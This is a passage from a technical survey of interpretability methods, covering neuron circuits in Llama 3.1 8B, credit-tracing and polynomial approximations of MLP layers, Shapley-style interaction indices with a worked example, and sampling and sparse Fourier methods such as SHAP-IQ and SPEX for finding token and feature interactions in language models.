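They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", and "The athlete that the manager" with "likes". They scored each neuron on 300 such pairs, using relevance patching with the half rule. On 40 new pairs, they kept only the neurons with the highest scores, called the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb as strongly as before, and complete if removing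 it eliminates the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, although Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. The same pattern held when the researchers scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of a paired sentence.

This contrasts with the result for the small model Pythia-70M, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The different results may be partly due to what counts as a neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector. They instead used the hidden units, before the output weights mix them, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Their explanation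 is that the layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes these units natural parts to study, unlike the output coordinates.

The test is convincing within its scope because the final measurements come from the original model. If the half rule had ranked the neurons badly, keeping the top 200 wouldn't have worked. However, choosing a verb form is a simple task with a fixed sentence pattern. The test also removed only MLP neurons, so attention heads could still carry information from the subject to the verb.

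The researchers also tested the instruction-tuned version of the model on a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. This requires identifying the state first. They found small sets of neurons that represent this intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer.

A list of 200 neurons does not identify the interactions, because each neuron is a product of two readings, and each reading can depend on thousands of earlier units. The method also scores the strength of each connection between two neurons, but the score combines credit passing through the gate with credit passing through the other reading. A strong connection could therefore mean that the earlier neuron opened the gate, or that it supplied the signal the gate let through. Distinguishing these cases would require separating the two routes.

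### Reading attention and MLPs as lookups

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) keep some of these routes separate in *Every Component is a Lookup*. Their method, UNPACK, treats an attention head and an MLP layer as the same operation, $\phi(S)\,U$. The scores $S$ determine which entries to look up, $\phi$ turns the scores into weights, and $U$ contains the vectors to retrieve. In attention, $\phi$ is the softmax and $U$ holds the value vectors of earlier tokens. In an ordinary MLP, $\phi$ is the activation function and $U$ holds the output vectors of the neurons.

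Credit flows backward in two steps. A layer's credit is first divided among the retrieved vectors according to how much each contributed. Each vector's share then goes to the earlier components that raised its score. For attention, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the second step. One gives all the credit to components that affected the key, while the other splits it equally among the routes through the key, the query and the value.

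On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the best version with all three routes gave the most credit to the correct name 97% of the time, compared with 21% for the best version with only the key route. Much of this difference comes from the first token, which attracts attention by default. Without that token, the figures are 98% and 58%.

Ranking the correct name first is a weak test on its own, because the model copies that name. The researchers therefore also traced the model's preference for the name that appears twice over the correct one. The repeated name's first mention got about three times as much credit as its second. This is expected, because the second mention is known to trigger heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the repeated name. The method also recovered the three known connections between types of heads, each through the right route in at least 95% of cases.

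This is good evidence that freezing two of the three factors discards important information, but the researchers didn't test unequal shares, so it doesn't show that equal thirds are right. The gap between the two mentions also appeared in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

However, GPT-2 and Pythia don't have gated MLPs. Each neuron in their MLP layers always retrieves the same vector. In a SwiGLU layer, the second reading scales that vector and can reverse it, so what the layer retrieves also depends on the input. The formula doesn't include this second factor. Extending it to Llama or Qwen would require another rule for sharing credit, which would have the same problems as before.

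### Fitting a polynomial to the layer

The quadratic approximation by Belrose and Rigg keeps joint effects instead of dividing them, because each pair of inputs gets its own coefficient.

They can calculate the coefficients from the weights because they assume normally distributed inputs. A neuron's reading $y$ is then also normally distributed, and the covariance between the neuron's activation $\phi(y)$ and an input $x_j$ is

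$$\text{Cov}(\phi(y),\,x_j) = \text{Cov}(y,\,x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\phi'(y)]$$

The last factor is the average slope of the activation function, which has a simple formula for ReLU. These covariances are enough for the best linear fit. For the quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg treat every product $x_ix_j$ as an additional input. They prove that the resulting averages over several variables can be reduced to averages over $y$ alone.

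For a single ReLU unit whose pre-activation $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic approximation is about $0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y^2$. It explains 97% of the variance in the unit's output, while the best straight line explains 73%.

The derivation also covers gated layers, but a quadratic fits them less well. Take a SwiGLU neuron whose gate reading $g$ and input reading $h$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best quadratic is about

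$$0.21\,h + 0.50\,gh$$

and it explains 82% of the variance. The linear term alone explains only 12%, so most of what this neuron does is a joint effect. Allowing a cubic term in $g^2h$ raises the total above 99%. But a full cubic fit is far more expensive. With 4,096 inputs, there are about 8.4 million products of two inputs for each output, and about 11 billion products of three.

Belrose and Rigg measured the quadratic's accuracy, more than 95%, on artificial images that imitate real digits, so the figure is optimistic even for their small digit network.

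The approximation also showed how the network changed during training. The linear fit's error began to rise sharply between about 500 and 1,000 steps and kept rising until around step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's error stayed nearly constant. The network therefore seems to have begun with mostly linear patterns and then learned to use pairs of pixels.

To check that the approximation reflects what the network uses, the researchers removed the strongest directions of the *linear* fit from every test image. The original network's accuracy fell below 50% after they removed four directions and was close to guessing after they removed all ten, although people could still read the digits. This is strong evidence that the linear part reflects what the network uses, but it doesn't test the interaction matrices, which are the reason to prefer a quadratic fit.

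Language models may be much harder, because many of their features are rarely active. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on one token in a thousand and is zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 0.32, so a normal distribution with the same variance would almost never produce a value above 2. The calculated polynomial would then fit the layer's behaviour when the feature is close to zero, but could be badly wrong on the few tokens where it is present.

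## Shapley interaction indices: definitions, a worked example and their cost

Reading interactions from the weights is hard in a gated MLP, where each product includes a nonlinear activation, and harder still in a stack of layers. Researchers can instead mask some of the inputs, run the model again and record the output, without looking at the weights. This works for any architecture, but they need a rule for turning many runs into one score for each group of inputs. They have mostly taken these rules from work in game theory on how to divide a team's earnings among its members. The rules give different scores even for a very simple function, and each added input doubles the number of runs needed for exact scores.

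### The model as a game

A value function $v$ gives the model's output for each subset of the inputs, with that subset kept and the rest masked. The inputs can be words, tokens or SAE features. Take

$$f = 2a + 3ab + 4abc$$

at $a = b = c = 1$, and set masked inputs to zero. The eight subsets give:

| Inputs kept | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
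| Output $v$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Möbius coefficient $m$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The Möbius coefficient of a group, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is what remains of the group's output after subtracting the coefficients of all smaller groups inside it:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For all three inputs, this is 9 − 5 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 4. When masked inputs are set to zero, the coefficients are the terms of the polynomial.

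The coefficients of all the groups inside $S$ add up to $v(S)$, so they describe the model exactly. But there is one coefficient for every subset. Some researchers argue that only a few matter in trained networks, and if so, an explanation could list only those. Otherwise, a short explanation has to include the effects of large groups in the scores of smaller ones.

The Shapley value divides the whole effect, including interactions, among single inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all orders of adding the inputs one at a time. In the six possible orders, $b$ adds 3, 7, 0, 0, 7 and 0, which averages 2.83. Equivalently, the Shapley value splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the group's members, so $b$ gets half of 3 and a third of 4. The values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 4.83, 2.83 and 1.33. They add up to 9, but they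 don't show that $b$ and $c$ have no effect without $a$.

### Scores for pairs

The interaction between $a$ and $b$ depends on what else is present. If $c$ is masked, the joint effect beyond the separate effects is 5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 3. If $c$ is kept, it is 9 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 7. In general, for a group $S$ and a set $T$ of other inputs that stay in place, it is

$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

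Each index averages this quantity over all sets $T$, with different weights. Below, $n$ is the number of inputs, $s$ the size of the group and $t$ the size of $T$.

| Index | Weight of each set $T$ | Weights for $c$ masked and kept | Score of ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | $\frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | $\frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 5 |
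| Shapley–Taylor, top order | $\frac{s}{n}\big/\binom{n-1}{t}$ | 2/3, 1/3 | 4.33 |
| Faith-Shap, top order | $\frac{(2s-1)!}{((s-1)!)^2}\cdot\frac{(s+t-1)!\,(n-t-1)!}{(n+s-1)!}$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 5 |

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices for groups of any size in 1999. The formula for each stays the same whether one is scoring only pairs or larger groups too. The other two indices require a maximum group size, here two, and treat groups of that size differently from smaller ones.

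*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives each group below the maximum order only its own Möbius coefficient. It divides the coefficient of each group above the maximum order equally among the maximum-order groups inside it. With a maximum order of 2, the 4 from $abc$ adds 1.33 to each of the three pairs.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead fits all the scores together by weighted least squares, so that the scores of the groups inside each subset add up as closely as possible to the model's output when only that subset is kept. The fit must be exact when all inputs are kept and when none are, and it weights very small and very large subsets more than middle-sized ones.

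| | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4.83 | 2.83 | 1.33 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Only the last two rows sum to the output of 9. In the Shapley interaction index, the single scores already sum to 9, so adding the pair scores counts the joint effects again. Subtracting half of each pair's score from each member's single score corrects this. With three inputs, the corrected scores always match Faith-Shap's, but with four or more they can differ.

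Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores give different errors when used to predict the output for the other six subsets. Shapley–Taylor is exact for each input alone but too high by 1.33 for every pair; for $a$ and $b$, it predicts 6.33 instead of 5. Faith-Shap is off by only 0.67 on all six subsets, but it gives $b$ and $c$ negative scores although neither ever lowers the output.

All four indices would give the same pair scores if the function had no products of three or more inputs. A single bilinear layer has none, so if masked inputs are set to zero, each pair's score is its term in the layer's sum. The choice of index starts to matter when layers are stacked, and matters more as the products include more inputs. The next table shows a product of ten inputs that equals 1 when all ten are present.

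| Index | Score of each pair | Total for all 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.111 | 5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.022 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.055 | 2.45 |

Faith-Shap offsets the excess with negative scores for the single inputs. The number of pairs that count as important at a given threshold would therefore differ greatly between indices.

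### What each index gives up

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule for single inputs that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always have the same effect get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output gets a score of zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with everything kept and the output with everything masked.

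For groups, many rules meet all four. Each index needs another condition to single it out, and some drop efficiency.

| Index | Efficiency | Additional condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | recursion |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | recursion, merging |
| Shapley–Taylor | yes | larger groups' effects go only to the top order |
| Faith-Shap | yes | best fit over all subsets |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | best fit over all subsets, merging |

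Recursion means that the score for $a$ and $b$ is the score of $a$ when $b$ is always present, minus the score of $a$ when $b$ is always absent. In the example, this is 7 − 2 = 5. Merging means that if two inputs are fused into one, the fused input's score is the sum of the two original scores. Faith-Banzhaf is the least-squares fit with equal weight on all subsets. It gives the same pair scores as the Banzhaf interaction index, but in the example it predicts 8.5 instead of 9 when all inputs are kept.

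Each choice has good arguments against it. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least half of the inputs are present. With three inputs, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero, which seems wrong when no single input can produce a 1. Shapley–Taylor, which is efficient, attributes the whole vote to interactions, with a score of 1/3 for each pair and zero for each single input. Faith-Shap is also efficient, but it gives 1/3 to each single input and zero to each pair.

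Tsai and colleagues argue against Shapley–Taylor with an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 to friction. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the true friction, while Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1. Because nobody achieves anything alone, Shapley–Taylor sets every individual score to zero and divides the total output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on the index as well as on the model.

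### The mask changes the result

The scores depend on how one masks an input. If masked inputs in the worked example are set to 0.5 instead of 0, the Möbius coefficient of $ab$ falls from 3 to 1.25 and its Shapley interaction index from 5 to 1.5, even though the function is the same. All seven groups then have non-zero Möbius coefficients, compared with three before, so the same model can look sparse or dense depending on the mask.

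Text has no obvious zero value to represent a missing word. Dhamdhere and colleagues set the word's embedding to zero, Tsai and colleagues delete the word, and others replace it with a special token. Each choice produces input unlike ordinary text, so some of the measured interaction may be the model's response to the unusual input.

One alternative is to average the output over realistic values of the masked inputs. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) describes two standard ways to do this. The marginal version draws the masked inputs from the data without regard to the kept ones, while the conditional version draws only values that occur together with the kept ones. For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the data always has $x_1 = x_2$, with both equal to 1 in half of the cases. We explain the output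 at (1, 1).

| Kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, $x_2$ has no effect and there is no interaction. In the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so each input has a coefficient of 0.5 and the pair has −0.5. The model never combines the two inputs, so this interaction comes from the data. The marginal version avoids it, but can create input combinations that never occur in the data, such as (1, 0).

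When a language model generates text by sampling, two runs on the same subset of inputs can give different outputs, so an input with no effect can seem to have one. *llmSHAP* (2025) analyses how this randomness affects the Shapley axioms and proposes deterministic variants that restore them.

### Two exponential costs

An exact score requires the model's output for every subset, which takes $2^n$ runs. All the indices can then be calculated from those outputs with no further runs. The number of scores also grows quickly, since there are $\binom{n}{k}$ groups of size $k$.

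| Inputs | Model runs | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | 91 | 364 |
| 25 | 34 million | 300 | 2,300 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ | 499,500 | 166 million |

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared estimators in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and evaluated every subset only for problems with at most 25 inputs, which is about one sentence of text.

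Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided running the model on every subset of words by using Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words, then computing exact interactions among those. This takes little computation, but it can miss words that matter only in combination. Most other methods run the model on a sample of the subsets and estimate the rest.

### How SHAP-IQ reuses each run

The obvious way to estimate a pair's score is to sample sets $T$ and compute $\Delta$ for each, which takes four runs. Those runs are then of little use for other pairs. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearrange the sum so that every run contributes to every score. In the worked example, the Shapley interaction index for $a$ and $b$ becomes

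$$\tfrac12\big[v(abc) + v(ab) + v(c) + v(\varnothing) - v(ac) - v(bc) - v(a) - v(b)\big]$$

and the score for $a$ and $c$ contains the same eight outputs with different signs. For instance, the run that keeps $a$ and $b$ has an output of 5, which adds 2.5 to the score for $ab$ and subtracts 2.5 from the score for $ac$. In general, the weight of a run depends only on how many inputs it keeps and how many of those belong to the group being scored.

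SHAP-IQ usually runs the model on all very small and very large subsets, because there are few of them and they have high weights. It samples from the rest and divides the output for each sampled subset by the probability of drawing that subset, so the estimate is correct on average. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 movie reviews of 14 tokens each, using a version of the small language model DistilBERT trained to judge sentiment. The reviews were short enough to check the estimates against exact values. SHAP-IQ was much more accurate than the earlier sampling methods for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor, but direct regression was more accurate for Faith-Shap. In one review, the pair "not" and "bad" had a strongly positive score, which fits the positive meaning of "not bad".

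The main weakness of this kind of sampling is its variance. Thies and colleagues prove a variance bound that grows as $n^{k-1}$ for groups of $k \geq 2$ among $n$ inputs. With 100 inputs, triples need 100 times as many runs as pairs to get the same bound.

Their own method, ProxySHAP, first fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a simple condition, such as "$a$ and $b$ are kept and $c$ is masked", so the trees' interactions can be calculated exactly. ProxySHAP then uses SHAP-IQ's sampling to estimate the interactions in what the trees failed to fit. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both few and many runs. It also beat ProxySPEX, a method designed to find a few strong interactions in long prompts. But the sampling correction often made the estimates worse when there were many inputs or the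 order was high, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 inputs. For longer texts, the accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on how well the trees imitate the model.

### The tensor-network shortcut

TN-SHAP, the method of Heidari and colleagues, also replaces the model with an imitation, but one with a different structure. The imitation represents each input $x_i$ by two numbers, $\varphi_i(x_i)$ and a constant 1, where $\varphi_i$ can be a small learned function. Masking $x_i$ sets the first number to zero. The imitation must be linear in each pair when the others are held fixed, and its table of $2^n$ coefficients must be expressible as a small tensor network, like the ones for stacked bilinear layers.

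This assumption requires low rank rather than sparsity. For example, the product $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_n)$ has $2^n$ Möbius coefficients at $x_i = 1$, all equal to 1, but its coefficient table has rank one.

To find the Shapley value of $b$, one evaluates the imitation with $b$ kept and with $b$ masked, and takes the difference. For every other input, one enters $t$ times its kept version plus its masked version. Because the imitation is linear in each input, the result expands into a sum over all subsets of the other inputs, in which a subset of size $s$ is multiplied by $t^s$. The worked example already has the right form, and gives

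$$0 + 3t + 7t^2$$

The 3 is the total effect of adding $b$ to subsets with one other input, and the 7 is the effect of adding it when both other inputs are present. Evaluating the polynomial at three values of $t$ recovers its three coefficients. The Shapley weights for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of $b$ is 3/6 + 7/3 = 2.83, as before. With $n$ inputs, this method takes $2n$ evaluations instead of $2^n$, and the interaction index for a pair takes $4(n-1)$.

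These scores are exact for the imitation but may not be exact for the model. Heidari and colleagues tested TN-SHAP on a small neural network that predicts the course of diabetes from ten measurements. They compared TN-SHAP's scores with exact ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both sets of scores point in the same direction.

| Order | TN-SHAP | Regression-based sampling, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
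| 1 | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.175 |

TN-SHAP took 3 to 5 milliseconds per case, plus about 65 milliseconds for fitting, while the sampling method took more than 600. Speed was its only clear advantage, since both methods recovered the pairwise interactions only roughly and the three-way interactions hardly at all. Even the exact calculation would have needed just 1,024 runs of the model. Heidari and colleagues fitted TN-SHAP's imitation of the model to small neighbourhoods of similar cases, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for text. They have not tested the method on language models.

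### Interactions between tokens

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, asked whether interactions between tokens follow the grammar of a sentence. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in gaps using the text on both sides. They replaced tokens with the padding token and compared the models' output probabilities $p$:

$$\frac{\lVert p(\text{all}) - p(\text{without } i) - p(\text{without } j) + p(\text{without both})\rVert}{\lVert p(\text{all})\rVert}$$

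This takes only four runs per pair, but it is a very rough approximation to Shapley–Taylor. It measures the interaction only when all other tokens are present, so in the worked example it would give 7 for $a$ and $b$ before scaling. It also discards the sign.

Interactions were weaker for tokens that were further apart or further from the predicted token. To separate the effect of grammar from that of distance, Singhvi and colleagues compared pairs with the same positions relative to each other and to the predicted token. They measured grammatical distance by counting the links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's structure. Wherever the correlation was statistically significant, grammatically closer tokens interacted more. The effect was stronger in BERT, especially for tokens far apart in the text. Reporting only the significant correlations may make the effect look more uniform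 than it is, but if they were due to chance alone, some would have gone in the opposite direction.

Similarly, tokens in the same idiom interacted more than average at all distances in BERT, but only at longer distances in GPT-2. Using Faith-Shap on single reviews, Tsai and colleagues found that "Never" and "forgot" each lowered a BERT model's estimate that a review was positive, while their interaction raised it by 0.818.

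*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) measures how the presence of one token changes the credit that AttnLRP gives to another in Gemma 3. In a medical prompt, "embolism" increased the credit for "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" reduced the credit for "embolism". A Shapley index gives the pair only one number, so it could not show this asymmetry. The evidence is two example prompts, so it mainly illustrates what the method can show.

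### SAE features as the players

The same approach can measure interactions between a model's internal features. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one position in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1 8B. They left the rest of the activation unchanged and measured behaviours such as choosing the right verb form. They then calculated how much of the variation between subsets the features' separate effects could explain. In the worked example, separate effects leave 25% of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise interactions reduces this to 3%.

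The language models were often much closer to a plain sum of separate effects. For verb agreement in Mistral, these effects typically left only about 2% unexplained. When Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE directions with random rotations of them, the figure rose to 12%, and the rotations did worse in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The low figure is therefore partly due to the SAE's choice of directions. Adding pairs raised the average correlation between predicted and actual subset rankings from 0.978 to 0.996.

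This is some of the best evidence that interactions between features can be weak in large models, but the test's design favoured that result. It covered only 16 features at one position, so it could not detect interactions between positions or with the features that stayed in place. Most of the tests also used fairly late layers, where less computation remains for features to interact in. The choice of mask mattered too, since halving the features' contributions instead of removing them reduced the measured interaction in eight of nine settings.

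Interactions were much stronger when features were added instead of removed. In the addition test, 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B were added in 1,024 combinations, and the effect was measured on 1,400 exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairwise interactions still left 39%. Some of that 39% may be estimation error, because the pairwise model's 137 coefficients were fitted to only 512 combinations. Even so, testing each direction alone would have predicted the combined effect badly.

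## SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding interactions in long prompts

Exact interaction scores take $2^n$ runs of the model, and most methods that use fewer runs still list every group up to a chosen size. A 1,000-word text has about 8 trillion groups of five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by assuming that only a few groups matter and that those groups are small. If that holds, tens of thousands of carefully chosen runs are enough to find the groups that matter.

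### The Fourier form

SPEX doesn't search for Möbius coefficients. It uses another exact way of writing the value function, with one Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ for every group of inputs $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs that the mask keeps. A group adds $F(T)$ to the output if the mask keeps an even number of its members, and subtracts it if the number is odd. Take the earlier worked example without its third input, $v = 2a + 3ab$:

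| Group | none | a | b | a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when only this group is kept | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Fourier coefficient | 1.75 | −1.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

If the mask keeps only $a$, the groups containing $a$ change sign, and the output is 1.75 + 1.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 2.

The same function has two non-zero Möbius coefficients and four non-zero Fourier coefficients, so the number of interactions depends on the form used as well as on the model. A product of five inputs has one non-zero Möbius coefficient and 32 non-zero Fourier coefficients. If a function's only non-zero Fourier coefficient is the one for all five inputs together, it has 32 non-zero Möbius coefficients.

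The Fourier form copes with noise better than the Möbius form. Each Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, with plus and minus signs, while a Möbius coefficient adds them up. With ten inputs and random errors of about 0.1 in each output, a Fourier coefficient is off by about 0.003, but the Möbius coefficient of all ten inputs is off by about 3.2. An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers looked for Möbius coefficients and failed in practice for this reason. The squares of the Fourier coefficients also add up to the average squared output, so it is easy to see how much a short list of coefficients leaves out. In the example, dropping the pair's coefficient loses 13% of the variance.

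### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX sorts all $2^n$ coefficients into a small number of bins, then works out which group is responsible for each large bin.

1. It gives every input a random eight-bit code and derives 256 masks from these codes. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, the bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of all groups whose members' codes combine to the same result. (Combining means adding the bits without carrying, so 01 and 10 give 11.)
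2. It runs the model on altered copies of the 256 masks. Each copy flips a fixed set of inputs, so that kept inputs become masked and masked ones become kept. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's members.
3. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.
4. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found from every bin they fall into. This can leave another bin with a single large coefficient, so it repeats the search until it finds no more.

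Two large coefficients can land in the same bin. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the two-bit codes 01, 10 and 11, the pair $a, b$ shares a bin with $c$ alone. SPEX uses three independent sets of random codes because groups that collide under one set will probably land in different bins under another.

The method saves the most through its choice of flips in the second step. Flipping one input at a time would show which inputs belong to a group, but 1,000 words would need 1,000 flips. SPEX instead takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code designed for noisy communication, and needs only 55 if no group has more than five members. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when small coefficients in the bin add up. Correct decoding is guaranteed if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so the guarantee allows three wrong signs for a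 pair and none for a group of five. In practice, SPEX also uses the size of each measurement to estimate how reliable its sign is, which can help it decode some groups that the guarantee doesn't cover.

For 1,000 words, this comes to 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. A prompt split into 20 sentences needs 21,504, so having fifty times as many inputs only doubles the number of runs. The method is wasteful for 14 inputs or fewer, because the planned number of runs exceeds the number of possible masks.

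### Tests on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, a version of DistilBERT rated movie reviews, with words as the inputs. In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from the datasets HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP. For both datasets, the value function measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

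The main measure was faithfulness, the share of output variance ($R^2$) that an explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The table's single-input column gives the better result from LIME and Banzhaf values, which both score each input separately. The next column gives the best result from the older interaction indices, where the researchers could compute one.

| Task and input length | Single-input scores | Older interaction indices | SPEX |
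|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

On short inputs, SPEX does about as well as Faith-Banzhaf, the best older index, though sometimes slightly worse on HotpotQA. Its advantage is that it still works on longer inputs, where the older indices take too much computation. But on the longest inputs, interactions improve the prediction by only 0.07 to 0.12 over single-input scores, and much of the variance remains unexplained. Shapley values do far worse than either, often with a negative $R^2$, but the comparison is unfair because they are designed to divide up the output for the full prompt,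 not to predict the output for random masks.

In the removal test, each method chose a fixed number of inputs to mask, aiming to change the output as much as possible. On inputs of 32 to 63 words or sentences, masking SPEX's choices changed the output more than masking any other method's on DROP and HotpotQA, and about as much as masking those of the pairwise indices on reviews. On longer inputs, SPEX beat the single-input methods.

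HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer, so the interactions can also be compared with human judgement. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated what share of their sentences the annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of runs. This measure is lenient, because an entry consisting of one marked sentence would get full credit even though it involves no combination. In a more striking example, the text had 128 sentences, which form 341,376 possible triples, and the strongest triple was exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked.

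### Four words in the trolley problem

The best evidence that SPEX can find something useful comes from an experiment that changed words in a prompt instead of masking them. In a modified trolley problem, the trolley is heading *away* from five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "False" 92% of the time.

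Shapley values pointed to the two occurrences of "trolley" as the main cause. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever"), which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing only "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

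So the list of four words was a better guide to fixing the error than the single-word scores. It is less clear that all four have to act together. Changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough, but the summary doesn't include a result for that.

### Nested interactions and tree ensembles

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it makes a second assumption, that interactions are nested. If the coefficient for three words is large, the coefficients for the pairs and single words among them are probably large too.

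They checked this on 20 examples each from review classification and image captioning, using SPEX with enough runs to reach an $R^2$ above 0.9. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and counted how often the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. The average rate was always above 80%.

Part of this nesting comes from the Fourier form. A pure product of three inputs, with no separate effect for any smaller group, has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three, so it would look perfectly nested. The finding is useful for designing a search, but it does not show that a model first combines two words and then adds a third.

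ProxySPEX exploits nesting by fitting gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs on random masks. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A tree splits the masks by whether they keep a certain word, then splits each part by another word, so a path with three splits can represent an interaction of three words. At each step, training adds the split that most reduces the error, so it easily finds a triple whose words already have some effect alone or in pairs.

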